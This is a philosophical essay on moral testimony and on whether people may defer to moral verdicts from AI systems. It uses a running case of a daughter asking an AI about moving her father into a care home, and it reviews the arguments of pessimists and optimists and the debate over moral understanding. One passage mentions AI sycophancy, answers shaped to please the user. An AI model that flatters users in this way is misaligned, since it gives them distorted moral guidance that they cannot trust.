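# Moral testimony and deference to the moral verdicts of AI

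## What is moral deference, and why is it thought suspect?

Moral deference is believing a moral claim because someone else believes or asserts it, without seeing for oneself why it is true. People defer on most subjects, and learn much of what they know about geography, medicine or history by taking the word of others. Many philosophers find deference more suspect when the subject is morality. Readers usually trace this idea to Immanuel Kant's view that each person must give the moral law to himself, but most of the literature on moral deference dates from the past three decades. The subject now also matters in practice, because people ask AI systems moral questions and get answers.

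Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, relies on a map app for directions in New York because he does not know the streets well, and he sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines a second app, Google Morals, which answers any moral question a user types in. A diner wonders whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of the animal, and learns from the app that eating it would be wrong. Howell thinks something is amiss if the diner believes this only because it was the app's answer. He grants that moral judgements can be objectively true and that some people know a good deal about which ones are, so his objection cannot be that there are no moral truths for the app to get right.

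In a more everyday case, Judith's father has dementia. Before he fell ill, he told her he never wanted to live in a care home. He now wanders out at night and has twice left the gas on. Judith looks after him alone and cannot keep doing so much longer. She describes all this to an AI system and asks whether it would be wrong to move him into a home against his earlier wish. The answer is no. Judith believes it and asks nothing further.

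### Deference and advice

Judith received a verdict, meaning an answer to a moral question, apart from any reasons given for it. If it had come from a friend, it would have been a plain example of moral testimony, which is a statement that a moral claim is true, offered to others as a ground for believing it. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) calls such testimony "pure" when it comes without supporting reasons.

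A person can hear testimony without deferring to it. For Howell, whether she defers depends on what sustains her belief, whatever first prompted it. Suppose the AI also points out that Judith's father made his request while he could still look after himself, and that he dreaded being left among strangers, which need not happen in a home ten minutes from her flat. Judith thinks this over, finds that it fits what she knows of him, and concludes that the move is permissible. The AI's reply prompted her thinking, but her belief now rests on what she sees in her father's situation. She has taken advice, which hardly anyone objects to. Hills considers moral advice acceptable when the hearer critically assesses it.

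A remark in Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) suggests a test for deference. A hearer who holds a belief for her own reasons will not give it up just because her adviser's view changes. If Judith simply accepted the verdict, a contrary answer the next morning would remove the only support for her belief.

Judith can defer to the AI even when it gives her reasons. She might receive six paragraphs of argument, skim them, and believe the conclusion because the AI reached it. Alternatively, she might give the verdict some weight alongside her brother's opinion and her own sense of what she owes her father, and then make up her mind. Pessimists mostly accept this second use of the verdict, but object to a belief that rests on the verdict alone.

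Deference does not require testimony. Howell imagines a brain scanner that reveals what a person really thinks about a moral question, and finds adopting the belief from the scan just as problematic as adopting it from testimony. He says the same of deferring to one's past self. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has also forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion wrong, it seems odd for him to adopt that belief just because he once held it. Nobody is lying to him or manipulating him, so the unease must have some other source.

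Howell defines deference in terms of an act of believing, usually someone else's, and it is unclear whether an AI system believes anything. This makes little difference, because Judith's belief rests on the system's answer in the same way whether or not the system believes it, and Google Morals is itself only an app. Moral deference can therefore cover every case in which a person forms and keeps a moral belief because another party holds or states it, and not because she sees the reasons for it.

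### Kinds of deference

Judith could act on the verdict without believing it, signing the papers while still undecided about whether the move is permissible. Howell calls this active deference and gives the example of wearing whichever shirt his wife recommends, with no view of his own about which looks best. In doxastic deference, a person comes to believe the claim. Howell finds it plausible that active deference is harmless when choosing shirts but not in moral matters, though he focuses on doxastic deference.

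That kind of deference varies with what the person is missing. Judith may be missing facts, such as how fast her father's illness will advance or how people with dementia tend to fare after such a move, and she trusts the AI's verdict because it has far more of this information than she does. This is empirical moral deference, in which she relies on non-moral expertise to form a moral belief. Howell sees little wrong with it, though he allows that it might be irresponsible to take even the facts on trust when the moral stakes are terribly high.

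Or Judith may have the facts but be unable to weigh them. She thinks that she should respect what her father asked of her and that she must keep him safe, but she cannot tell which matters more. If she relies on the AI to work out what her own values imply, her deference is derivative. Howell gives the example of a believer who asks a priest whether to lie to her parents when they ask if they were good parents. She thinks that lying is wrong and that she must honour her father and mother, and the priest acts as a moral calculator, weighing the two for her. The case is less clear if the person knows that the adviser is working from her values but does not know which ones, or how they lead to the verdict. She may not even know that the values are hers. An AI system that had picked up Judith's outlook from months of earlier conversations could easily leave her in one of these positions.

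In foundational deference, a person adopts a new basic value because another party endorses it. Suppose Judith has never thought that a wish still counts once the person who had it can no longer remember it. This time the AI answers that such wishes do count, in their own right, and that the move would be wrong. She accepts this on the AI's word, and so adopts a value that does not follow from any she already held. Howell finds this kind of deference the most troubling. Derivative deference also troubles him somewhat, and it troubles him more when the person knows less about where the verdict came from.

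The ranking can be hard to apply. The same sentence from an AI could lead one user to defer empirically and another to defer foundationally, and Judith may not know which she is doing. Sliwa (2012, *In defense of moral testimony*) also doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between learning how to apply a norm and accepting the norm itself. If she is right, many real cases will fall between derivative and foundational deference. When someone learns from an AI that respect for her father extends to wishes he has forgotten, her deference is arguably partly derivative and partly foundational.

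### The asymmetry thesis

The asymmetry thesis is the claim that separates the two apps. In Howell's version, moral deference has something wrong with it that non-moral deference generally does not, and this makes moral deference worse, all else being equal. The thesis contrasts morality with ordinary factual matters but does not make it unique, since Howell thinks deferring about beauty is suspect for much the same reasons.

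The thesis requires only that it would have been better to reach the same moral knowledge without deferring. It does not imply that moral deference is always wrong, or that non-moral deference is always fine. Howell does not hold that a person who defers on a moral question is worse off, all things considered, than if she had refused. If she can learn a moral truth by deferring, and could learn it otherwise only at substantial cost, he thinks that perhaps she should almost always defer, since she might otherwise do something impermissible. He compares this to using a flathead screwdriver when no Phillips is available, which is the right choice even though a Phillips would have been preferable. Howell finds it hard to fault the act of deferring, and locates the shortfall in the character of the person who defers.

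Both sides agree that moral deference is sometimes appropriate. Young children must defer to become moral agents, and sociopaths often should defer. Normal adults should defer in emergencies, when doing nothing would have dire consequences. Hills adds adults who have good reason to think their judgement is too biased or flawed, and Fileva adds people who have severe brain damage or are very drunk. The dispute is about competent adults with time to think. Judith is roughly in that position, although she is tired.

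Philosophers usually support the thesis by appealing to their intuitions about such cases, which people outside the profession might not share. Andow (2019), in *Why don’t we trust moral testimony?*, tested this on 301 people recruited online. Each considered one sort of claim: that a painting is large, that a painting is beautiful, or that an action is immoral. They rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, whether it is legitimate to rely solely on a friend's word for the claim, and whether a person who did so would know it to be true. They also rated the same belief when it came from firsthand experience.

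The average knowledge rating for the size of a painting was 46 from firsthand experience and 47 on a friend's word. For the immorality of an action, it was 37 from firsthand experience and −22 on a friend's word. The asymmetry thesis predicts this pattern. The legitimacy ratings are less clear. Relying on a friend scored −32 for moral claims and −1 for size, but moral claims also scored lower from firsthand experience, and the additional drop for testimony was not statistically significant. The size of a painting is also unusually easy for a friend to get right, so a comparison with, say, a medical diagnosis might have given a different result.

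Andow also asked how often people disagree or deceive one another about such matters. Perceived disagreement accounted for about 36% of the gap in legitimacy between moral and factual testimony, and perceived deception accounted for about 35% in a separate analysis. Neither explained much of the gap in knowledge. Ordinary suspicion of moral testimony therefore seems to be only partly a suspicion of the people who give it.

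### Pessimists and optimists

Pessimism is the view that moral deference by a mature adult is defective in some way, even when the source is reliable. Optimism is the view that moral deference is often legitimate, and sometimes required. The two sides often argue over a case that Sliwa takes from Hills. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has realised that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she talks to a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it.

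Pessimists typically claim that there is something wrong with Eleanor relying on her friend's word, even though the friend is reliable, and that the case bothers people because the question is a moral one. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. They might agree that Eleanor's deference is off-putting, but think this is because well-informed people disagree about eating meat. In that case, deferring on a disputed point of economics should be off-putting too, and the problem would not be special to morality.

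Careful pessimists make only a modest version of the first claim. Crisp defends the view that relying on moral testimony is morally or epistemically regrettable, but only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh the badness. Fileva holds that moral deference needs a justification in each case, whereas outsourcing other kinds of reasoning does not. She sees nothing wrong with letting a companion work out a restaurant tip merely because it is convenient. On her view, Judith could likewise have the AI calculate care-home fees to save herself trouble, but that would be a poor reason for letting it settle whether she should move her father.

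In *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* (2011), Robert Hopkins distinguishes two explanations of what could be wrong with believing a source one knows to be reliable. The paper is about judgements of art, but he also applies this central distinction to morals. On an Unavailability account, testimony of the relevant kind does not make knowledge available to the hearer. On an Unusability account, it can do so, but some further norm makes it improper to form a belief that way.

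Hopkins argues that turning down knowledge can be coherent, even though belief aims at truth, because experts do it regularly. A historian may consider a colleague at least as good a judge as herself, and may think that the colleague's word offers her knowledge on a point at the core of their field, yet decline to adopt the view until she has worked through the reasoning. The norm she follows only restricts when she may form a belief, and never requires her to believe something for reasons unconnected with its truth.

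If testimony cannot provide moral knowledge, the AI's verdict gives Judith a true opinion at best. If the knowledge is available but unusable, she may be in a position to know that the move is permissible and still ought not to settle the question by taking the AI's word. A pessimist who thinks moral testimony is too unreliable to give knowledge might change position if the AI became more reliable. One who holds an Unusability account would need some other reason. Fileva similarly distinguishes epistemic from moral objections to deference, and finds the moral ones more common and more plausible.

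Curtis writes in her introductory essay *Moral Testimony* (not Hills's survey of the same title) that the most common view among philosophers is that testimony cannot give moral knowledge. Several leading pessimists, however, concede that it can. Hills, Hopkins and Philip Nickel object instead that it leaves the hearer without moral understanding, a grasp of why the claim is true. Howell and Crisp appeal to virtue, Julia Driver to autonomy, and Guy Fletcher to the feelings that should accompany a moral judgement. Fileva rejects all four explanations but remains a pessimist, and looks for the source of the unease in how a community governs itself morally.

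The optimists include Sliwa, Linda Zagzebski, and Daniel Groll and Jason Decker. Karen Jones had already defended a narrower claim in 1999, that a man who is bad at recognising sexism and racism should take the word of women who are better at it. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, holds that deference can be right when the moral stakes are high, but he too finds something fishy about it and offers his own explanation.

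## Can another's word give moral knowledge?

People learn about almost every subject from each other's word, so anyone who holds an Unavailability account of moral testimony has to explain what about morality stops testimony from passing on knowledge. The simplest suggestion is that there is no moral knowledge to pass on.

### Moral truth and moral disagreement

Hills asks why anyone should refuse to trust moral testimony when they could gain knowledge by trusting it. The refusal is no longer puzzling if moral judgements are not true or false. If they express attitudes, "moving him would be wrong" is closer to a protest than to a report, and Judith cannot come to know it on a friend's word, just as she cannot acquire a taste for olives by hearing that they are delicious.

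On this view, however, she could not come to know it by careful thought either, and the pessimist wanted to rule out only testimony as a source of moral knowledge. A relativist might do better by saying that moral truths exist but depend on the values of the person judging. A friend with different values could then tell Judith only what is true for the friend. But Judith could still learn from an adviser who reasoned from Judith's values, so relativism counts against foundational deference but not against derivative deference.

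Suppose instead that there are objective moral truths and that people can know them by thinking. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, argues that testimony then transmits warrant, the support a belief needs to be knowledge, in the same way on moral and non-moral subjects. McShane calls this the No Difference Thesis and finds support for it in all the major theories of testimony. Those theories differ on what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. Reductionists think she needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as having found him right before. Non-reductionists think she may believe him unless she has a reason for doubt.

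If Judith asks her friend Ruth, a retired nurse who has given her sound advice for twenty years, a reductionist would point to that record, and a non-reductionist would ask whether Judith has any reason to doubt Ruth now. Neither test depends on what the testimony is about. If Judith can learn from Ruth that a home has a vacancy, she can apparently also learn from her that it would be permissible to take it. Harman (2019) likewise thinks, in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, that people can surely gain moral knowledge from testimony, even if there is some truth in the worry about deference.

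A pessimist could reply that moral testimony usually fails some further condition. The stakes may be too high for a hearer to take anyone's word. Howell answers that some moral questions are trivial, such as whether burping at the table is wrong, and some factual ones are grave, such as whether the rivets in an aeroplane's wing will hold. The pessimist may instead raise the credentials problem. It is hard to establish that someone is a reliable moral judge without already knowing the right answers. This would prevent knowledge only if a hearer had to establish reliability first, and Howell doubts that she does. A tourist can learn the way from a stranger she knows nothing about. If she first had to know from another source that the stranger was reliable, and then that this source was reliable too, she could never know anything.

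The objection from disagreement is harder to dismiss. Thoughtful people give conflicting answers to many moral questions, and they have no agreed method for settling who is right. When Ruth tells Judith that the move is permissible, Judith knows she could easily have asked someone just as thoughtful who would have said the opposite. This may cancel the support Ruth's word would otherwise give her, much as a walker should stop relying on a signpost after learning that half the signposts in the district point the wrong way.

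Howell finds this fairly plausible but does not think it explains the asymmetry. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet deferring about that seems, if anything, worse than deferring about a controversial case. Deference also remains suspect when the hearer has no idea that people disagree and has a real expert at hand. Moreover, if thoughtful opponents prevent Judith from learning the answer from Ruth, they should also prevent Ruth from knowing it through her own moral intuition, which would leave no experts to defer to. Basing pessimism on disagreement therefore leads towards scepticism about moral knowledge in general.

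These replies show that disagreement does not explain the unease, but they do less to show that testimony can give knowledge in a contested case. Judith surely knows that families disagree about care homes, and everyone's agreement about torture does not help her. One friend's word may well not be enough to give her knowledge on such a question. But the same is true of a contested question in economics, and the people who disagree with Ruth's conclusion would also disagree with Judith's if she reached it herself.

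### McGrath's puzzle

If moral testimony is no different from other testimony, it is harder to explain why moral deference seems odd. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents this as a problem for moral realists, who believe there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks or prefers. Where facts are deep and unobvious, some people are usually better placed to discover them, and others can sensibly take their word.

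Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, illustrate the puzzle with two cases. Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is, and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. John regards Stephanie as a moral expert, and believes that eating meat is permissible solely because she says so. If realism is true, John's deference should seem as ordinary as Luc's, but it seems suspicious. McGrath does not go so far as to conclude that realism is false, and mainly wants to show how formidable the puzzle is. Davia and Palmira argue that it arises not only for realists but for anyone who thinks that the answers to moral questions do not depend on whom you ask, including many philosophers who think that moral truths come from the nature of agency.

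McGrath limits the puzzle to what she calls pure moral deference, using "pure" in a different sense from Hills. The person who defers must know as much about the non-moral facts as the adviser and be thinking as clearly. This excludes two requests that don't look suspicious. John might ask Stephanie which charity saves the most lives per dollar, in which case she only supplies a fact, or he might ask her to grade the essay of a student who has annoyed him all term, because she is less biased. Deference does look suspicious if John slaps a man at a colloquium for misreading his question, and his only defence is that Stephanie told him it was permissible.

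Davia and Palmira base their answer on this restriction. They use Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic peers as two people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question and equal in general intellectual virtues such as thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. If John and Stephanie know the same facts and think equally well, they appear to be peers. In that case, Stephanie is not an expert relative to John in the way the geographer is relative to Luc, so the analogy fails.

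One could object that Stephanie might have extra, purely moral evidence. Davia and Palmira reply that an opponent of realism cannot say this, because such evidence would have to concern objective moral facts, which the puzzle was meant to cast doubt on. An opponent who says instead that the evidence depends on Stephanie's attitudes or culture assumes from the start that morality is not objective.

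Deferring completely to a peer is odd on any subject. Suppose John is 30% confident that eating meat is permissible and Stephanie is 90% confident. Some philosophers think he may stay at 30%, some that he should move to about 60%, and others that he should suspend judgement, but none of them thinks he should adopt her 90%. If John has never considered the question and knows none of the evidence, then Stephanie, as his peer, knows none of it either, so he shouldn't rely on her.

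This explains John's case well, but it does not cover Howell's app, Google Morals. Howell stipulates that the app is reliable, so it is not the diner's peer, yet relying on it still seems wrong to many people. Davia and Palmira accept that there may be moral experts outside the cases that raise the puzzle, and their explanation gives no reason not to defer to them. It also gives little reason to object to Judith's deference. The AI has far more information about dementia than she does, and she is exhausted, one of the conditions they exclude from pure deference. On their account, her reliance on the AI should look less suspicious the more it surpasses her.

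Blanchard (2018), in *Moral realism and reliance on moral testimony*, gives an answer that extends to such cases. Constant surveillance is normally wrong, even though it is a very good way to find out what someone is doing. Similarly, deferring to a reliable judge could be morally objectionable even if it is a good way to find out moral truths, and realists are committed only to its being a good way to find them out. The puzzle therefore troubles realists only if moral deference is objectionable as a way of getting at the truth, which Blanchard thinks unlikely. In the standard cases, people tend to feel that something is wrong with the agent, and the usual explanations appeal to moral ideals such as autonomy or acting for the right reasons. If this is right, pessimists should give up the Unavailability account and explain why Judith should not accept moral knowledge that she could have.

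### Revising a judgement on another's word

Some pessimists might grant that testimony should affect what Judith believes, but deny that she may form a moral judgement based on it. Lee, Robson and Sinclair explore a view of this kind in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, and for Judith it includes her father's old wish and the gas he left on. Higher-order evidence bears on whether she has responded properly to the first-order evidence. In their example, a diner quickly works out her share of a bill as £17.88, then learns that the other nine people at the table, all as good at arithmetic as she is, got £17.99. She should be less sure of her answer, because the others' agreement suggests that she made a mistake.

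Lee and colleagues explore the view that moral testimony can be higher-order evidence but not first-order evidence. On this view, if Judith has no opinion about the move, she should not form one just because her brother has told her his. If she has concluded that it is permissible, and her brother, who knows the same facts, thinks it is wrong, she may become less confident or suspend judgement, but she should not switch to his view on his word alone.

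Lee and colleagues ask whether the usual reasons for pessimism would also rule out revising a judgement, without trying to prove that testimony fails as first-order evidence. Most of these reasons would not rule out revision. Some pessimists, for instance, think that a moral judgement must come with the right feelings or with a grasp of why it is true. Judith breaks neither rule by becoming less sure, because she acquires no new judgement. Concern for her autonomy also seems compatible with changing her mind because of what someone else tells her. Suppose she learns from a reliable source that, when she last thought about the move, a drug was impairing her reasoning without her noticing. She should trust her conclusion less, and doing so looks like a good use of her autonomy.

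The two roles are hard to keep apart, though, if confidence comes in degrees. Suppose Judith is 80% confident that the move is permissible, and her brother gets such questions right three times out of four. If his judgement is independent of hers, his dissent should bring her down to about 57%. If Ruth, who is equally reliable, has separately reached the same conclusion as him, Judith should drop to about 31%. Other people's word has then made her 69% confident that the move is wrong, because their dissent is as much evidence for "wrong" as it is against "permissible".

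Anyone who thinks Judith should go no further than suspending judgement therefore needs a rule about when she may hold a moral belief, and cannot say that she lacks evidence. Lee and colleagues allow this, since they use "evidence" loosely and do not insist that the case for pessimism is strictly about evidence. But the view then belongs with Unusability.

Lee and colleagues suggest one restriction that is peculiar to morality. Sally and Bertie are equally reliable moral judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong. Sally never eats it, while Bertie eats nothing but steak and invests in factory farms. Lee and colleagues think that Sally's word should count for more. They tentatively explain this by saying that the aim of moral inquiry is to get people to act rightly together, which Bertie's testimony does nothing to advance. They report that one of their referees did not share the intuition.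 It is hard to see why Bertie's hypocrisy should matter to Judith if he is sincere and as reliable as Sally, though in real life hypocrisy is often a sign that someone is unreliable or insincere. An AI system has no father to look after, so Judith cannot check its verdict against its conduct.

### Is an AI's answer testimony?

Most philosophers think that a speaker testifies only if she intends to communicate something. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) presumes that current AI systems have no such intentions, while acknowledging that some philosophers disagree. If he is right, the AI did not, strictly speaking, testify to Judith.

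That affects how she could have gained knowledge, but it does not settle whether she did, since people also learn from thermometers and footprints.

Bell recommends modelling the AI as if it were a human testifier, without supposing that it is one. Judith would then ask about the AI, as she would about Ruth, whether it is competent in the subject and whether anything might distort its answer. She would have reason to worry about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. If her message clearly showed that she was desperate for relief, the permissive verdict might reflect her wishes more than her father's situation. She would discount a flattering friend's word for the same reason. If the AI were competent and not simply agreeing with her, she could learn from it in much the same way as from Ruth.

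In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) set a stricter condition, that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. Ruth answers for what she tells Judith, who can go back and complain if it was careless. On this view, if nobody accepts responsibility for the AI's verdict on the care home, Judith has no justification for believing it, however accurate the system is. This seems too strict if accuracy alone can ever justify reliance on a machine. But the AI's verdict may come with nobody who answers for it, as Ruth does for her advice.

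Judith could also treat the AI as an instrument. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reviews several theories of how people gain knowledge from instruments. On Ernest Sosa's theory, a user's justification for relying on an instrument grows as it keeps giving correct results. Alan Millar gives the example of a fuel gauge, which shows half full because the tank is half full. Both ideas are awkward to apply to moral verdicts. Judith may never find out that a verdict was wrong, as a driver with a faulty gauge does when the petrol runs out. And whatever makes the move permissible does not act on the AI as fuel acts on a gauge. Any connection probably runs through the human moral judgements the system learned from, so its answer would reflect some of their insight and mistakes.

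Freiman thinks that neither category fits. Theories of instruments deal with signs and readings but leave out what a chatbot's sentences state, while theories of testimony assume a human speaker. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", which takes account of both the answer's content and its non-human source. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* argues that AI output can be real testimony and that no intermediate category is needed. The label matters little for Judith, because under any of these descriptions she needs the AI's answers to depend reliably on what is right.

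Another worry is that the AI does not care whether its answers are true. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their listeners, and that this care is a kind of respect that listeners owe them in return. Almotahari concludes that large language models are not cooperative speakers, because nobody owes them such respect.

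A source can be indifferent to the truth and still be reliable, as a thermometer is. Indifference therefore does not rule out gaining knowledge from a source, but it removes one common reason to trust it. Ruth wants Judith to get this right, so she has a motive to admit when she does not know enough to answer. A system with no such concern might answer just as fluently when it had little basis for its answer. Judith would need some other reason to trust it, such as its record on questions like hers.

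### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if she had that assurance, she would still have to decide what to do with her own thoughts about her father. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) discusses this choice for expert fields such as medicine and finance, where some AI systems already outperform human experts.

AI preemptionism, as Lange calls it, is the view that the answer of a recognised artificial authority should replace the user's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski has defended the corresponding view of human authorities, and the main argument for it concerns track records. If an AI answers 90% of a series of yes-or-no questions correctly and Judith answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 34 questions in every hundred, and the AI will be right on about 27 of those. Unless Judith can tell which seven she got right, she should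 expect to lose accuracy whenever she lets her own view overrule the AI's, so she will do best by adopting its answer every time.

Lange objects to preemptionism because an authority may have missed a reason that the user has. Users are more likely to overlook this when an AI has an impressive track record, because they may assume that it has already taken everything into account. Many systems also give no reasons that people can follow, so a doctor who replaces her reasoning with the system's diagnosis may not understand the grounds for it. Instead, Lange proposes a total evidence account, on which the AI's output is one reason that the user combines with her own.

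In the detailed version, the user defers by default. She withholds or reconsiders deference if the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees, or if she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. When none of the conditions holds, Lange says the user should defer strongly. Unlike a preemptionist, though, she has to keep her own reasons in mind, since otherwise she could not notice that the AI had missed one. The view also answers the track-record argument at its weakest point, because a user who knows something the AI does not can sometimes tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about.

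For a preemptionist, Judith's response should depend only on whether the AI is a recognised authority on questions like hers. If it is, she should set aside her own view of her father's wish and her brother's opinion, and believe that the move is permissible. On the total evidence account, she would have several reasons to hold back even from a generally impressive system. Doctors' tests of a system on the prognosis of dementia do not show that it is good at weighing a promise against a danger. If her brother disagrees and is a good judge of such things, that matters too. She may also remember something she never told the AI, such as how frightened her father was during a week in hospital, when he recognised nobody. Lange would let her tell the AI this and ask again, or weigh it against the verdict herself.

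Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the standard for an artificial authority, which includes sustained accuracy in a domain and continuing checks on reliability. Narrow medical imaging systems come close. The standard is harder to apply to moral advice, where people dispute what counts as an accurate answer. Until an AI meets it there, Judith could still use the verdict as Lee and colleagues suggest, as a reason to recheck her own thinking, provided she has some reason to believe that the AI judges at least as well as her brother.

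Suppose an AI did meet the standard and none of the four conditions applied. Judith has weighed her father's wish against his safety for weeks and finds them evenly balanced. The AI's verdict then persuades her that the move is permissible. The no-difference thesis implies that she could now know this. But if her brother asked why their father's safety outweighs what he wanted, she could tell him only that the AI had said so.

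## Does a moral verdict bring moral understanding?

Even if Judith knows that the move is permissible, she does not understand why. Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that this is the main thing wrong with moral deference. Even philosophers who reject her view often start from her account of understanding.

### Six abilities

On that account, a person who understands why a moral claim is true believes the claim, believes the correct reason for it, and can do several things with the two. Suppose the move is permissible because Judith's father is no longer safe where he is, and because a home near her flat would not leave him among strangers. If Judith understands this, then in the right circumstances she can:

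1. Follow someone else's explanation. When Ruth points out that he made his request while he could still look after himself, Judith sees what this has to do with the gas.
2. Explain it in her own words. She can answer her brother without reading from her phone.
3. Reach the conclusion from the reasons. Even without a verdict, the gas, the wandering and the nearby home would have led her to think that the move is probably permissible.
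4. Reach the right conclusion in a similar case. A neighbour promised his mother never to sell her car, and she has since lost most of her sight. Judith can work out that he may sell it.
5. Find the reason, given the conclusion. If she heard only that the move is permissible, she would point to the danger, and not to the fact that her father will never remember what he asked for.
6. Find the reason in a similar case. If she heard only that the neighbour may sell the car, she could say why.

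The phrase "in the right circumstances" allows for lapses. Judith does not lose her understanding if she cannot explain herself at three in the morning, just after bringing her father in from the street. The abilities also come in degrees, so understanding does too. But the claim has to be true. If the move is wrong, Judith cannot understand why it is permissible, however well she argues for it.

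Hills distinguishes moral understanding from knowing why something is right or wrong. Croce (2019), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, gives the example of Emily, who has published widely in ethics and tells Peter, a first-year student, that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Peter has good grounds to trust her, so he now knows that plagiarism is wrong and why. But he may not understand how anyone can steal words that their owner still has. If a friend then offered to give him an essay, he would not know whether it would be wrong to hand it in as his own.

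Dishaw (2024) calls the general approach the "explanatory picture" of moral understanding and finds it in much of the literature. The picture may be incomplete, because a person could explain well why an act is wrong and still not count its wrongness as a reason against doing it. It would be odd to say that she fully understood the matter.

### Why understanding might matter

Hills's argument against relying on testimony has two premises and a conclusion:

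1. Moral understanding matters, because people need it to judge new cases, to be virtuous and to act in a morally worthy way.
2. Deferring to a verdict does not provide it.
3. So mature adults have strong reason not to rely on moral testimony.

Sliwa quotes her as concluding that we have strong reasons "neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral ...".

The need to judge new cases is the easiest part of this to accept. A month after the move, the staff ask Judith whether they should lock her father's door at night, and whether to correct him each time he says his dead wife is coming to fetch him. If she understood why the move was permissible, she would have somewhere to start. With only the verdict, she has to go back to the AI. She can do that easily, since the AI is always on her phone, but she will only ask about problems she has noticed, and it takes some understanding to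 notice that a locked door is a moral problem. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, add that if people who had merely followed an AI's advice lost access to it, they would be no better off morally than before they used it.

The claim about moral worth is harder to assess. A morally worthy action is a right action done for the right reasons. Kant held that a shopkeeper's giving the correct change has moral worth if he does it out of duty, but not if he does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but she thinks his action also lacks moral worth, because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right.

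Suppose Judith is tempted to tell her father that they are just going out for lunch. She asks the AI, which answers that this would be wrong, so she tells him the truth. Howell would say she may well be acting for the right reason. He imagines Sally and Bobby, who both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, which she now knows, and she need not think about the priest. Howell thinks Sally's position is more natural.

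His reply works only if an act's wrongness can itself be the right reason to avoid it. On the accounts of moral worth that Hills has in mind, the agent has to respond to whatever makes the act wrong. Judith would have to tell the truth because, say, her father would be terrified to find himself left somewhere without warning, and she would not learn that from the verdict alone.

An AI's answer might bring moral understanding if it gives reasons as well as a verdict. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons, and that people can then act for those reasons. Hills accepts that the knowledge can be passed on but denies that it is enough, since the hearer still lacks understanding. Her view seems too strict. If Judith learns from the AI how much the lie would frighten her father, and is honest with him because she cannot bear to frighten him, it is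 hard to say what her motive lacks.

Julia Markovits goes further and defends some actions based on testimony alone. As Hills reports her view, what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. On this view, a patient whose doctor tells her to take a medicine has good reason to take it, and she does the right thing for the right reason when she does. Hills objects that this makes it hard to distinguish the patient's action, which responds to what the doctor said, from the doctor's, which responds to how well the medicine works.

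Sliwa thinks critics of moral testimony blame a person's reliance on testimony when the problem is the ignorance that came before it. In one of her cases, a man at a lake cannot decide whether to ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, so he phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child. Perhaps the rescue is less worthy than it could have been, but he was already ignorant before he phoned. If he had trusted his own judgement instead, knowing that his friend's was better, he would have been risking the child's life. Sliwa also finds it odd to worry about his moral credit, since nobody would ask whether a poor swimmer who called to a friend to jump in got full credit for saving the child.

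Hills could agree with nearly all of this, since the man would clearly have been a better person if he had not needed to phone. The premise that understanding matters therefore still holds, though mostly as a claim about what people should hope to have. It is much less clear that every worthy action requires understanding.

### Can a speaker pass understanding on?

A bare verdict contains no reasons, so Judith cannot learn from it why the move is permissible. At most it could prompt her to work out the reasons, and then she would be using the fifth ability on her own. Hills thinks that even a speaker who supplies the reasons will not usually give her understanding, because understanding consists of abilities, and people acquire abilities, such as swimming, by practising.

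In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and is not separate from moral knowledge. On this view, Emily understands plagiarism better than Peter because she knows more about it, such as what intellectual property is and how plagiarising a text differs from infringing its copyright. She can therefore rule out more incorrect explanations. If she told Peter enough of what she knows, he would understand plagiarism too. Riaz also argues that moral understanding is a kind of moral knowledge, and Howell suspects that anyone who really knew why a moral claim was true would already have most of the abilities Hills describes.

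Croce objects that more information may not bring understanding. Emily could give Peter every reason anyone has offered for thinking plagiarism wrong, and he could believe them all without seeing how any of them supports the conclusion. Similarly, a patient can learn from her doctor that acid reflux makes asthma worse, and by what mechanism, and still not understand the explanation. Sliwa might answer that the patient lacks one more fact, namely how the mechanism leads to the symptoms. But the doctor could tell her that too, and she could take it on trust and still not understand.

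Sliwa also objects that Hills's list requires too much ability to explain. Her example is Julie, an honest and kind person who does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. When asked to explain, Julie shrugs and says that it was just the right thing to do. Sliwa finds it intuitive that Julie has deep moral understanding, although she would lack at least the second ability on the list. *Idealization in moral understanding* notes that, on Sliwa's view, even a gut feeling that something is wrong can be moral understanding. But a gut feeling can also come from prejudice, and a person who can say nothing about hers will find it harder to tell whether it does.

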